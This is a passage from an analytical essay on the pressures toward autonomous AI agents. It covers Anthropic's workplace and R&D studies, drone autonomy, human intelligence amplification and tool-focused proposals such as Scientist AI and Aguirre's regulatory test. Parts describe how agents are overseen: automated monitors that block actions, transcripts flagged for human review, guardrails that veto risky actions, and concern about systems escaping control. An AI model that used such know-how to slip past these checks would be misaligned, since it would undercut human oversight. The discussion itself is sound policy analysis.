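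The volume of output is better evidence of a shortage of attention. Hochstein reports that reading everything an employee's agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute, would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, where the total exceeds the 168 hours in a week. Engineers clearly can't supervise their agents by reading everything, although nobody needs to read every line, since much of the text probably records intermediate steps.

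Employees have responded by automating part of the supervision. Some have one agent check another's work, and one agent sorts the requests that other agents send to people. The sorting helps because, as one engineer complained, agents make trivial requests sound as urgent as serious ones. The share of Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. The 22% figure comes from using an AI classifier to label 2,000 one-line chat summaries, though some press accounts misreported it as a share of employees' working time.

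At Anthropic, a shortage of human attention created demand for more autonomous AI. But the shortage came from agents, which can work for hours after one instruction. An assistant that waits for its user at every step can't produce much more than the user has time to look at. The study therefore shows that some autonomy can lead to more, but it doesn't show that assistance leads to autonomy.

Wilmers and colleagues also tested whether agents' code was worse. They compared code written by a person's agents with code that person had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the project. Programmers deleted or reversed the two at similar rates. This doesn't show that checking agents' code is unnecessary, because people had been directing the agents and could correct them along the way. The comparison can't show how the code would have turned out without human direction.

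### Fewer junior hires

Anthropic also shifted its technical hiring away from junior employees. They fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires between early 2025 and mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. Their share barely changed in non-technical departments. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said in April 2026 that they were hiring less because of AI. Managers increasingly looked for judgement and the ability to work independently, and put less weight on technical knowledge.

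These proportions come from a fast-growing company. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that Anthropic had tripled in size within a year and was still hiring more technical staff than before. A company growing that quickly may want experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI, such as having too few managers to train beginners. But the managers' own answers suggest that AI was at least part of the reason.

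Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) summarizes a Guardian article in which outside researchers criticized the study's motives and framing shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. Investors may like to hear that a company's product lets it grow with fewer people. Anthropic published charts and totals but no raw data, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The study does include findings that are awkward for the company, including its admission that none of its measures to protect employees directly addresses the fall in junior hiring.

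### What Anthropic's customers did

For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reduction in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed.

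One company cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90% after it deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules. The company still wanted the documents checked, which created pressure for an autonomous checker. A firm can therefore want more autonomous AI because it takes review seriously. Neely doesn't mention whether AI had written the documents, so we can't tell whether faster drafting had created the need for reviewers. Checking against written rules is also easier to automate than judging whether a plan is wise.

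Another company decided it could manage without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. The AI augmented the executives, so the company didn't need an autonomous analyst. Both companies hired fewer people, but their cases point to opposite effects on the pressure to build autonomous AI.

The study can't show how common either response is. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers chose companies for variety and did not seek a representative sample. All were Anthropic customers, so the study leaves out firms that had tried Claude and given it up. Contractors, especially those abroad, lost work first, which a count of domestic layoffs would miss.

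### Researchers who use AI to build AI

Better tools may help AI researchers produce better AI sooner, including agents. Augmentation in this field can therefore increase the supply of autonomous AI even if it doesn't affect demand.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give the public a view of progress inside AI companies. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

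The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and AI leading the work, to full autonomy. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Claude led 26%, which leaves roughly 64% or more that people and Claude did together without Claude in the lead. None of the work was fully autonomous. Joint work was still the most common arrangement at Anthropic, but work that Claude led under human supervision, which is closer to delegation, had grown from almost nothing in six months.

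Anthropic produced these figures by extracting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouping them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Both could make the same mistakes, for instance by giving Claude credit for an idea that a researcher had mentioned in conversation. Such mistakes probably don't explain the whole rise from under 1% to 26%, though the exact share is uncertain.

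Delegating research can save time even if the agent fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a task takes a researcher 3 hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failed task from scratch. If the agent succeeds 25% of the time, delegating takes the researcher an average of 0.5 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.75 hours, which saves only 15 minutes. At a 50% success rate, it takes 2 hours and saves an hour. At 95%, it takes 0.65 hours, more than three quarters of which is checking. As agents become more reliable, checking takes up a larger share of the remaining human time and catches fewer mistakes. Both changes strengthen the case for dropping the check, unless the remaining mistakes are very serious.

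Anthropic already leaves most checks on its agents to software. IT之家 reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and that an automatic monitor blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system examines completed work and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further analysis. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person. People have so little attention compared with the agents' activity that they depend on other AI systems to choose the right transcripts for them to see.

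Waiting for experiments to run and a limited supply of chips also slow AI research. If experiments take half of a project's time, doing everything else instantly would only make the project twice as fast. A company would then gain less from removing people from the process than it might expect from the growth in agents' output.

The link between augmentation and autonomy is nevertheless more direct in AI research than in other fields, because the people with better tools are trying to build agents. It is unclear how much of the progress came from assistance and how much from delegation, since researchers now use both in the same project. They may also not be entirely free to choose between the two, because without an agreement among AI companies to slow down, a company that used less AI in its research would risk falling behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies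 to coordinate on such a slowdown, and Anthropic expects its figures to shift if they do.

### Drones and their pilots

Armed forces faced a shortage of human attention well before offices did. A remotely piloted aircraft still needs someone on the ground to fly it. It is a form of augmentation because it lets one person watch or attack targets thousands of kilometres away without being in danger. The US Department of Defense's 2011 roadmap for unmanned systems gave two reasons for making such aircraft more autonomous: they would need fewer people, and they would depend less on constant, fast communications links.

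Remote piloting made drone patrols so useful that commanders wanted more of them than the available pilots could fly. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that the Air Force had more than tripled its number of drone pilots since 2008, but had recruited only 110 new ones in 2013 against a goal of about 179. In January 2015 Air Force leaders said they needed to train 300 drone pilots a year but could train only about 180, and were losing 240 a year. Keeping one patrol in the air around the clock took about ten pilots. As in the review example, the increase in patrols meant that autonomy could save more of people's time.

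The Air Force responded to the shortage by cutting daily patrols from 65 to 60, training more people and raising the retention bonus from $25,000 to $35,000 a year. These measures made pilots' attention more expensive, which gave the Air Force another reason to use less of it. They also let the patrols continue with people in control, so a shortage can add to the pressure for autonomy for years before it changes who flies the aircraft.

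Jamming is a different reason for autonomy. In Ukraine, both sides block the radio signals between small attack drones and their pilots. A pilot whose signal is blocked can't control the drone, however fast or skilled they are, so augmenting pilots can't remove this reason for autonomy.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about seven drones per hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than one and a half with it. Each pilot would also get about five times as many hits from the same number of flights, which eases a shortage of pilots.

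In the most common version, the pilot still chooses the target and decides to attack. The software steers only the last part of the flight, where jamming is often worst and can stop the pilot from steering. Some units have avoided radio jamming by connecting the drone to its pilot with a thin fibre-optic cable. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but the better connection reduces the need for autonomy. If jamming starts to cut the link before the pilot has found a target, and a cable isn't practical, an army will have a reason to automate the choice of target as well.

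### Getting more out of human attention

Employers can also invest in scarce human attention. In Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), the economist Peter McCrory, who worked on both of Anthropic's workplace studies, observed that Claude struggled most with the most complex tasks people gave it, which made human oversight and direction more valuable. Axios concluded that the need for people could either hold back the gains from AI or multiply them. McCrory was speaking in January 2026 about models that Anthropic has since replaced, so people probably now add most on more complex tasks than they did then.

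Hiring experienced people is one way to act on this. An engineer in the 2025 survey called one of Claude's solutions "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only someone with experience would notice. Experts cost more, but they may review faster. For example, a reviewer on $60 an hour who needs 2 hours costs $120 per job. An expert on $150 an hour who needs half an hour costs $75 and delays the job less, so the firm has less to gain from removing the review. If the expert also needed 2 hours, the review would cost $300 and the firm would have more to gain from removing it.

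Better review tools can have the same effect as a faster expert. A tool that summarizes a long change and flags the riskiest lines leaves the decision with the reviewer. Companies also use agents to check other agents' work, which reduces the reviewer's workload by letting an agent decide instead. Developers can build both kinds of tool on the same model, so investment in review tools does not necessarily keep people involved.

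Some delays remain even when people are removed from the process. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, the programmer Blahunka (2026) describes having one agent manage others overnight as they added features to a phone app. The managing agent approved each plan, and two AI reviewers checked each change. The agents completed 11 features in 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time. Much of the remaining time that Blahunka measured went to steps such as building and testing the app. After a few changes to the process, the next run produced twice as many features. This is one person's project, but it suggests that some firms could gain as much from faster tests as from removing human reviewers.

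Firms may have trouble finding experienced reviewers later if they hire few beginners now. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied US payroll records up to September 2025. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it. The timing fits an effect of AI, though other changes in the economy may have contributed.

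Neely warns that a company that hires no juniors for five years will have no mid-level experts in ten. A firm can avoid the problem for a while by recruiting experts trained elsewhere, but not every firm can do this at once. Experts' time would then become more expensive, and AI that needs less of it would become more valuable. Employers who respond to today's shortage by hiring only experienced people may therefore reduce the pressure to build autonomous AI now but increase it in the 2030s.

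## 2025 to 2026: would more intelligent people want AGI less?

A shortage of experts would matter less if more people could become experts. Some writers on AI risk want to make this possible biologically, mainly by letting parents choose among genes for their future children. A strong version of human intelligence amplification would add 30 to 50 IQ points. A gain of 30 points would take someone from the average IQ of 100 to 130, which is roughly the top 2%.

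Unlike AI assistants, amplification would not fund agents, supply their training data or get users into the habit of delegating. Its effect on the pressure to build autonomous AI depends on what more intelligent people would want and what they could build.

### A project for after a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares recommend exploring the idea in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another companion to their 2025 book. They think alignment, making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, is solvable but far beyond today's researchers. They compare those researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a convincing theory of making gold from knowing how to make it. Most sciences can survive such mistakes, but they believe one made with superhuman AI would kill everyone. They argue that people a step or two beyond Einstein might notice when they were fooling themselves. Such people would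 also share most people's basic motives, whereas an AI system able to solve alignment would already be dangerous.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect such people to win a race against AI companies. The new researchers would need years or decades, so governments would have to shut down frontier AI development first. They call the prospects very uncertain and present amplification as one of several options that deserve more investment.

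This proposal would postpone superhuman AI without making anyone stop wanting it. The researchers would try to work out how to build it safely, and if they succeeded, the best argument against building it would be gone. But a halt would have to withstand the pressure to build AI for decades, so it matters whether amplification could also reduce that pressure.

### Embryo selection and stronger methods

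In fertility treatment, a clinic often creates several embryos and the parents have one implanted. Some companies already estimate each embryo's disease risks from its DNA, and parents can use a similar genetic score for intelligence. If they pick the highest-scoring of *n* embryos, the expected gain over a random choice is about

15 × *z* × √(*R*²/2) IQ points.

*R*² is the share of the variation in IQ across the population that the score predicts. The formula halves it because embryos from the same parents have about half as much genetic variation as the population. *z* is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.54 for ten embryos.

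Choosing among ten embryos gains 3.7 points if the score predicts 5% of the variation, and 6.3 points if it predicts 15%. Both percentages are plausible for current scores, though 15% is optimistic. The real gain is smaller if the best embryo fails to implant, or if the score predicts less well among siblings than among strangers.

Selection alone can't reach 30 points, because even with the better score parents would have to choose among trillions of embryos. Stronger methods would start by making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Scientists could then repeat the selection over several generations of cells, pick the best chromosomes, or edit many genes. Five rounds of selection that each gained 6.3 points would add up to about 30, but later rounds would probably gain less, because selection uses up genetic variation. All of these methods depend on solving open problems in stem-cell biology.

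The main advocate of these methods writes as TsviBT and worked on AI alignment for about a decade. TsviBT guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong amplification technically possible within five to ten years. The lower figure is less than Merge Labs raised in a single funding round. TsviBT is not a trained biologist. One reader guessed it would take about 50 years, because a slightly modified generation would have to grow up healthy before anyone tried larger changes.

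*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the much higher goal of creating many people seven standard deviations (105 IQ points) above the average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. Nobody has data on such people, so predictions about what they would want are especially weak.

### Why the pressure might fall

TsviBT argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025) that there would be less reason to gamble on AGI if millions of gifted people were already supplying what people say they want from it, such as cures for diseases, longer lives, new technology and cheap goods. Developers who wanted AGI for other reasons would also lose their best public justification.

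In this argument, gifted people are a substitute for AGI. They could replace it in medical research, but they could hardly process a million invoices overnight. An employer who wants to save on wages would still want agents, and so would an army that needs its drones to keep working when they lose their radio links. Gifted people could even increase the demand for agents. If they found ten times as many promising drugs, a laboratory would need more workers to test them, and agents might be the cheapest way to do the routine work.

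TsviBT also expects more capable researchers to see the danger for themselves. Someone who understands exponential growth well can be alarmed by the first thousand cases of a pandemic, while others wait until the hospitals are full. If many people who were clearly more capable than today's AI developers warned against AGI, the developers would find it harder to dismiss the warnings as ignorance.

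Some of today's developers already take the danger seriously and build anyway. Altman wrote in 2017 that superhuman AI could come into conflict with people, and he still runs a company that aims to build AGI. Amodei has called for AI companies to coordinate on slowing down, while Anthropic keeps releasing stronger models. TsviBT accepts that very intelligent people can deceive themselves when their work depends on it, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Most people would recoil from a needle just used on an HIV-positive patient, because they understand viruses well enough to fear something they can't see. A more intelligent researcher might understand AGI well enough to fear it in the same way.

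But even a developer who understands how dangerous AGI is may prefer to build it first if they expect a rival to build it anyway. Understanding the danger is not enough to end that competition, though more intelligent people might be better at negotiating a way out of it.

The argument also assumes that AGI would kill everyone unless somebody solved alignment first. More intelligent people should be more likely to judge correctly whether that is true. If AGI is less dangerous than TsviBT thinks, they might therefore want it more.

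Another argument is that a richer society could take better care of its gifted children. TsviBT suspects that some become AI developers partly because their schools or other children treated them badly, but has no idea whether this applies to 4% of them or 40%. Prosperity would also give governments more capacity to monitor AI research and negotiate treaties. Rich countries do have more capable regulators, but they also have most of the frontier AI companies.

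### The reversal test

TsviBT also argues that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk from AGI, because making them less intelligent would not, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the best one.

This applies a method for detecting status quo bias that the philosophers Bostrom and Ord proposed in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Suppose someone objects to longer human lives. The test is to ask them whether shorter lives would be better. If they say no, they are claiming that the current lifespan is about right, and they need to explain why, since few of the possible lifespans can be the best one. Bostrom and Ord applied the test to a hypothetical technology for raising intelligence and found a very strong case for using it, judged by its consequences.

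The test puts the burden of proof on the objector, who may be able to meet it, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a passage quoted in *Reversal test*. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that they missed a way to meet it, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

The first step is already doubtful for AGI. A population with no brilliant computer scientists would probably never build AGI, so lower intelligence might well reduce this risk, even if it made almost everything else worse. The step is even weaker for pressure than for risk, because investors put less money into a technology that nobody knows how to build. Someone who thinks less intelligence would reduce the pressure to build AGI can consistently expect more intelligence to increase it.

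The test also works best for small changes. If 100 is not the ideal average IQ, then either 99 or 101 is probably better, but this doesn't show that 150 would be better. TsviBT raises a related objection to the argument, that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change could leave regulators unable to cope.

### Why the pressure might rise

That objection comes from *HIA and X-risk part 2*, in which TsviBT collects reasons why amplification might make AGI more dangerous. TsviBT thinks many of them are wrong or overstated, but says some "give me some real pause".

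The most direct reason is that gifted people would speed up AI research. TsviBT distinguishes "Red" research, in which large companies scale up methods that already work, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Red research needs money and data centres as well as talent. Blue research depends more on hard ideas, so it should gain more from greater intelligence. Blue research is also harder to regulate, because inspectors can't find a theorist with an ordinary computer the way they can find a large data centre.

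Money and status would also draw talent to Red research. AI companies already recruit gifted people despite years of public warnings about the technology, and they could target the most intelligent young people. These recruits would make AGI look more achievable and so attract more investment.

Regulation would probably gain less. Passing a law takes explanation, negotiation and time for people to change their minds, and brilliant ideas speed up only part of that. Suppose that finding ideas takes up 80% of the time in Blue research but 20% of the time in lawmaking, and that more intelligent people find ideas twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, the research becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/2) = 1.67 times as fast, and the lawmaking only 1 / (0.8 + 0.2/2) = 1.11 times. These percentages are invented, but the research would speed up more whenever finding ideas takes a larger share of its time than of lawmaking's.

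TsviBT hopes that if everyone had access to the technology, a majority opposed to AGI would become better at restraining the minority who build it. But methods that work on embryos would do little for today's adults, so most voters and legislators would be no more intelligent for decades, while the first amplified children grew up and chose careers.

Alignment research might also gain less from more intelligent people than research on making AI more capable would. Developers can test thousands of ideas on current models and combine the ones that work. TsviBT thinks that the hardest alignment problems will appear only in actual AGI, and that each new insight tends to depend on earlier ones, which makes the work harder to divide among many people. Even if both kinds of research sped up equally, AGI would arrive sooner, and if alignment is behind now, it would still not be solved in time.

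The last major worry is that people could become more capable without becoming wiser. TsviBT compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. IQ is much easier to measure than wisdom, so it is easier to select for. *HIA and X-risk part 1* replies that good judgement is partly an intellectual skill, and that steering talented people away from dangerous work is itself a hard problem that more intelligence could help solve. That may be true, but the help could come too late if the same people had already built AGI.

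These arguments mainly concern how quickly people could build AGI, while the case for lower pressure mainly concerns how much they would want it. Both could be right, though nobody has measured either effect. Amplification might make the average person less interested in AGI and still raise the total pressure, if a few gifted researchers made AGI feasible.

### Objections from readers

In *New cause area* (March 2026), TsviBT proposed amplification to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good. One reader replied that developers are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper and easier to control than the most intelligent people, to need less sleep and to arrive much sooner. The reader said that no one is building it out of fear of a shortage of people with high IQs.

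TsviBT answered that the shortage still matters to the public case for AGI. A company asked to stop can say its rivals would continue. A worldwide ban would remove that excuse, so the company would have to argue that the world needs AGI, for instance to cure cancer. Another way to find cures would weaken that argument. This is a good reply about support for a ban, but TsviBT largely concedes the point about companies' present motives. TsviBT has also said that the effect on developers' motivation is presumably "not very large", since many of them want money, power or status.

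A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* concluded from the gifted people already alive that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. The reader first estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and said that almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI, citing the mathematician Terence Tao as one who doesn't. Ten years ago they might never have thought about the risk, the reader argued, but they no longer have that excuse. The estimate later fell to several million, which hardly affects the argument.

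It is some of the best evidence available about what gifted people do, but it has limits. Someone may stay out of the field because they think the risk is small or see nothing useful they could do. Many gifted people do not work on AI at all.

TsviBT replied that strategic competence probably requires both high intelligence and other, unknown traits, so raising intelligence would still help people who have those traits. Suppose the traits occur in one person in 1,000, regardless of IQ. Among 100,000 ordinary people, about 135 have an IQ above 145, and the chance that any of them also has the traits is only about one in eight. If all 100,000 gained 30 points, about 15,900 would be above 145, and about 16 of those would have the traits.

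So TsviBT's arithmetic is right, but the same multiplication applies to people with a talent for building AI. If one person in 100 has that talent, the same group contains about 159 gifted people who have it. Which side has more influence then depends on jobs, pay and laws, and AI companies currently pay far more than organizations that want to stop them.

### Twenty years to grow up

An embryo chosen today would be born in 2027. TsviBT allows 15 to 20 years before such a child could contribute to research, citing the mathematician John von Neumann, who was doing important work at about 20, though most researchers start later.

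| Route | Method available | First researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among ten embryos, about 4 to 6 points | Now | 2042–2047 |
| Strong methods, TsviBT's guess with large investment | 2031–2036 | 2047–2057 |
| Strong methods, a reader's guess | Not given | About 2075 |

Methods that work on adults would avoid the wait, but no implant has yet improved anyone's thinking, and TsviBT doubts that other methods for adults would be ready much sooner than genetic ones.

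Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

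Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for most of the speedup. Less than three months before their update, the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They wrote the update quickly and warn that their models may contain errors. But even if their forecast is a decade too early, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before any child chosen today leaves school.

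TsviBT argued in March that nobody should be more than 80% sure of AGI within 15 years, and that speeding up amplification is worthwhile even if AGI will probably come sooner. Suppose that AGI has the same chance, *h*, of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. If amplification would make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, the faster schedule helps only if AGI would have arrived in between. The chance of that is

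(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰.

With *h* at 5% a year, this is about 5%. At 10% a year it is about 1%, and at 20% about 0.01%. A forecaster who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive within ten years, and puts the yearly chance at 5% after that, gets 0.9%. So the case for amplification depends almost entirely on the possibility that AGI takes much longer than expected. These figures assume that amplification would certainly work. If it had a 10% chance of working, they would be a tenth as large.

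A halt would change the timing, and Lifland and colleagues' forecast explicitly assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. But a halt of two or three years would be too short for amplification to matter. Even with TsviBT's guess for strong methods, the halt would have to last more than 20 years, and today's voters and governments would have to maintain it for most of that time without help from amplified people.

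During a long halt, governments could close the large data centres that Red research needs, but theorists could continue Blue research and gradually make AGI easier to build. When the first amplified researchers grew up, those who joined the theorists would speed up that work. Whether this outweighed the work of those who chose alignment would depend on the rewards and laws of the 2040s and 2050s.

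### Motives before the children grow up

People respond to what they expect, so the prospect of amplification could affect the pressure to build AGI long before amplification produced any researchers. TsviBT thinks a credible plan would show that humanity doesn't need to risk everything on AGI. It might also make a halt easier to defend, because governments could present the halt as lasting only until more capable researchers had made AI safe.

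However, a cure in 2055 would not help a cancer patient in 2026, so a slower source of cures is a poor substitute for people who are already ill as long as AI companies can promise cures within a few years. Another reader of *New cause area* doubted that society would give up AGI if it could get AGI first. TsviBT was quite uncertain about this and encouraged someone to study why researchers pursue AGI and what would make them stop.

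The prospect could also make developers hurry. TsviBT suggests that today's AI companies might speed up for fear that more intelligent people would replace or stop them. A government might do the same if a rival country were raising its citizens' intelligence without sharing the method. But these fears make sense only if a programme to raise intelligence could succeed before AGI arrives. If AGI is a year or two away, none could, and the prospect gives developers little reason to hurry or to wait.

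The field is probably too small now to affect either side, though some funding is available. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, TsviBT (2026) invited scientists to propose projects ranging from chromosome engineering to policy research.

Public opinion is a larger obstacle. According to TsviBT, roughly 45% of people support choosing children's genes to prevent disease, and 30% support it to raise intelligence. Some readers of *New cause area* objected to any discussion of eugenics, and one warned that people have repeatedly persecuted groups they regarded as genetically inferior. TsviBT opposes coercion and wants the technology to be available to everyone, but its inventors would not control how governments used it.

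A campaign that tied a halt on AI to genetic selection could therefore lose supporters who want only the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two issues for much the same reason. They are willing to work with people who reject human enhancement, and would postpone the debate over whether to ban or subsidize enhancement until AI companies have stopped.

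## 2023 to 2026: proposals to favour tools over autonomous systems

Since 2023, several writers have proposed putting effort into AI that helps people think and act, and holding back AI that works on its own. Developers can build better tools this year, whereas an embryo chosen for its genes today would not become a researcher until the 2040s.

Most of their plans are forms of differential technological development, a principle Bostrom set out in 2002. The principle is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, because the order in which they arrive affects how long people are in danger. Suppose someone could engineer a deadly virus from 2030, but nobody could stop it spreading until 2035. Bringing the defence forward by two years would cut the dangerous period from five years to three. If the same research also brought the virus forward by two years, the period would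 still be five years.

Supporters of tools often claim that a tool is safer to build than an agent, because a person sees each suggestion before anything happens, and that building tools reduces the demand for agents. The first claim can be true even if the second is false. In that case, something else, such as a law, would have to limit the building of agents.

### Tools for alignment researchers and for defence

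In *Cyborgism*, Kees and Janus (2023) proposed a way to speed up alignment research without building automated researchers. They used language models trained only to predict text. Such a model can continue almost any document, but it has no aims of its own and tends to wander off the subject. AI companies usually train this tendency away, which also brings the model closer to being an agent. Kees and Janus would leave the model as it is and have a person supply the direction. Their main example was Loom, a program Janus had built, in which the model writes several continuations of a text. The user keeps the promising ones, cuts the rest and branches again, and can steer the text without writing any of it.

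This plan relies on voluntary restraint. Alignment researchers would avoid training agents, and would keep the best tools to themselves because other AI researchers could use them to build stronger AI sooner. Kees and Janus considered this the weakest part of their plan. They expected the tools to become harder to keep secret as they improved, and were prepared to abandon the project if the risk grew too large.

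Kees and Janus also explained how work on tools can turn into work on agents. An engineer can make a missile more accurate by improving its shape and aim, but no one can predict every gust of wind, so beyond some point the missile has to steer itself. Similarly, records of how researchers steer a language model could be used to train another model to do the steering. Kees and Janus therefore claimed that their tools were safer than agents, but not that the tools would make anyone want agents less. Janus also reported little direct benefit at first, saying that GPT-3 had not been much direct help with alignment research.

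In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a broader approach called d/acc, in which the "d" stands for "defensive", "decentralized" and other words. Developers would speed up technologies that make attacks harder, such as protection against pandemics, secure software and ways to check information, without giving one authority control of everything.

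Better defences could reduce the fear of what other people's AI might do, which is one reason for governments to race, but they would not reduce employers' wish to save on wages. Some defences would need to be autonomous, since a program that blocks a cyberattack within seconds can't wait for a person's approval. In January 2025 Buterin also favoured restraining AI by making people legally liable for the harm their AI causes and, if that was not enough, by creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two.

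### Keeping people useful

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes the most direct claim that tools can reduce the pressure to build agents. They worry that once AI does all the valuable work, companies and governments will have little reason to invest in people. They want developers to postpone that point by building AI that does part of a job and needs a person for the rest. For example, a company could build separate systems for making plans and carrying them out, and leave the choice of goals to people. Drago and Laine also recommend better interfaces, non-surgical brain–computer interfaces, and models that a small business can adapt to its local knowledge.

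In a footnote, they argue that if people are very good and cheap at some tasks, AI companies have less incentive to get good at those tasks. This agrees with the task model, but the argument works better for software that does one task than for a general agent. Suppose a general agent costs $10 billion to develop and would earn $200 million in each of 100 occupations, or $20 billion in all. If better tools kept people cheaper than the agent in 30 of those occupations, the developer would still earn $14 billion. Tools would have to protect more than 50 occupations before the agent lost money.

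Drago and Laine accept that agents may win in the long run, and hope to gain years in which people can acquire skills, wealth and a say in how AI develops. They cited Cursor, then the fastest-growing AI start-up, as evidence that this was possible, because it kept the programmer in charge. About a year later, Cursor's agents had more users than its autocompletion. Drago and Laine also extrapolated METR's measurements and expected AI to take almost seven years to reach 80% reliability on month-long software tasks, though they thought a breakthrough could shorten this. Lifland and colleagues now forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the period Drago and Laine hoped to extend may be much shorter than they expected.

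Their plan includes legal bans on AI systems owning assets, sitting on company boards or serving as senior executives. These bans would keep people in charge of companies, but a human director could still leave all the work to agents.

Work on AI for human reasoning aims to help people find out what is true and reach agreements. The Future of Life Foundation, a non-profit, ran a fellowship in 2025 for people building such tools. Talk to the City, an early example, collects the views of many residents so that a policymaker can explore them in detail. Drago and Laine imagine an AI auditor that could inspect a company's confidential records and report only whether the company had kept an agreement.

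An auditor like this could reduce the pressure that comes from distrust. On an invented scale, suppose an AI company gains 10 points if it and its rival both stop building agents, but loses 10 if it stops and the rival continues. If it continues, it gains 2 whatever the rival does. When the chance that the rival stops is *p*, stopping is worth

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

points on average, which is more than 2 only if *p* is above 60%. A company that is 50% sure of its rival will keep building. If a trusted audit raised that to 80%, stopping would be worth 6 points and the company would stop. The audit doesn't help if the company gains more by building agents than by a joint halt. The auditor would also be a narrow autonomous system itself, since its advantage is that no person reads the records.

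### An AI that explains and predicts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a different kind of tool in February 2025. They describe an agent as having intelligence, goals and the means to act, and they want to build a system that has only the intelligence. Their "Scientist AI" would have two main parts. One would produce theories to explain the available data and would estimate how likely each theory is to be true. The other would use those theories to answer questions. A doctor who asked whether a drug would help a patient would get a probability based on several theories of the disease and then decide on the treatment.

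Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop this kind of AI. If the AI works, scientists could get help with difficult problems without using an agent. This might reduce the demand for autonomous AI researchers, but only where people are content to plan and run the experiments themselves. Laboratories that want experiments to continue overnight would still have a reason to buy agents.

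Scientist AI could also raise the demand for agents. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause serious harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. An agent that makes fewer dangerous mistakes is worth more to a buyer, so the guardrail would complement agents, like a tool that lets people check agents' work faster. Bengio and colleagues hoped to persuade researchers, companies and policymakers to choose the safer design, but a company that preferred agents could ignore them.

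### Aguirre's test

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, relies much more on law. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who helps run the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, though he wrote the essay in his own name. He judges AI systems by three properties:

- Autonomy is strong if a system can do tasks of many steps without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. A self-driving car has strong autonomy.
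- Generality is strong if a system can do many kinds of task that its developers did not specifically train it for. GPT-4 has strong generality.
- Intelligence is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has strong intelligence.

Aguirre considers systems that combine all three properties the most dangerous, because only they could replace people wholesale and escape their control. He proposes regulating AI according to how many of the properties it has. Many of the requirements depend on a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough.

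| AI system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
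| Above either limit on computing | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The leading agents of 2026 would probably count as strong in all three, so their developers would have needed permission before training them.

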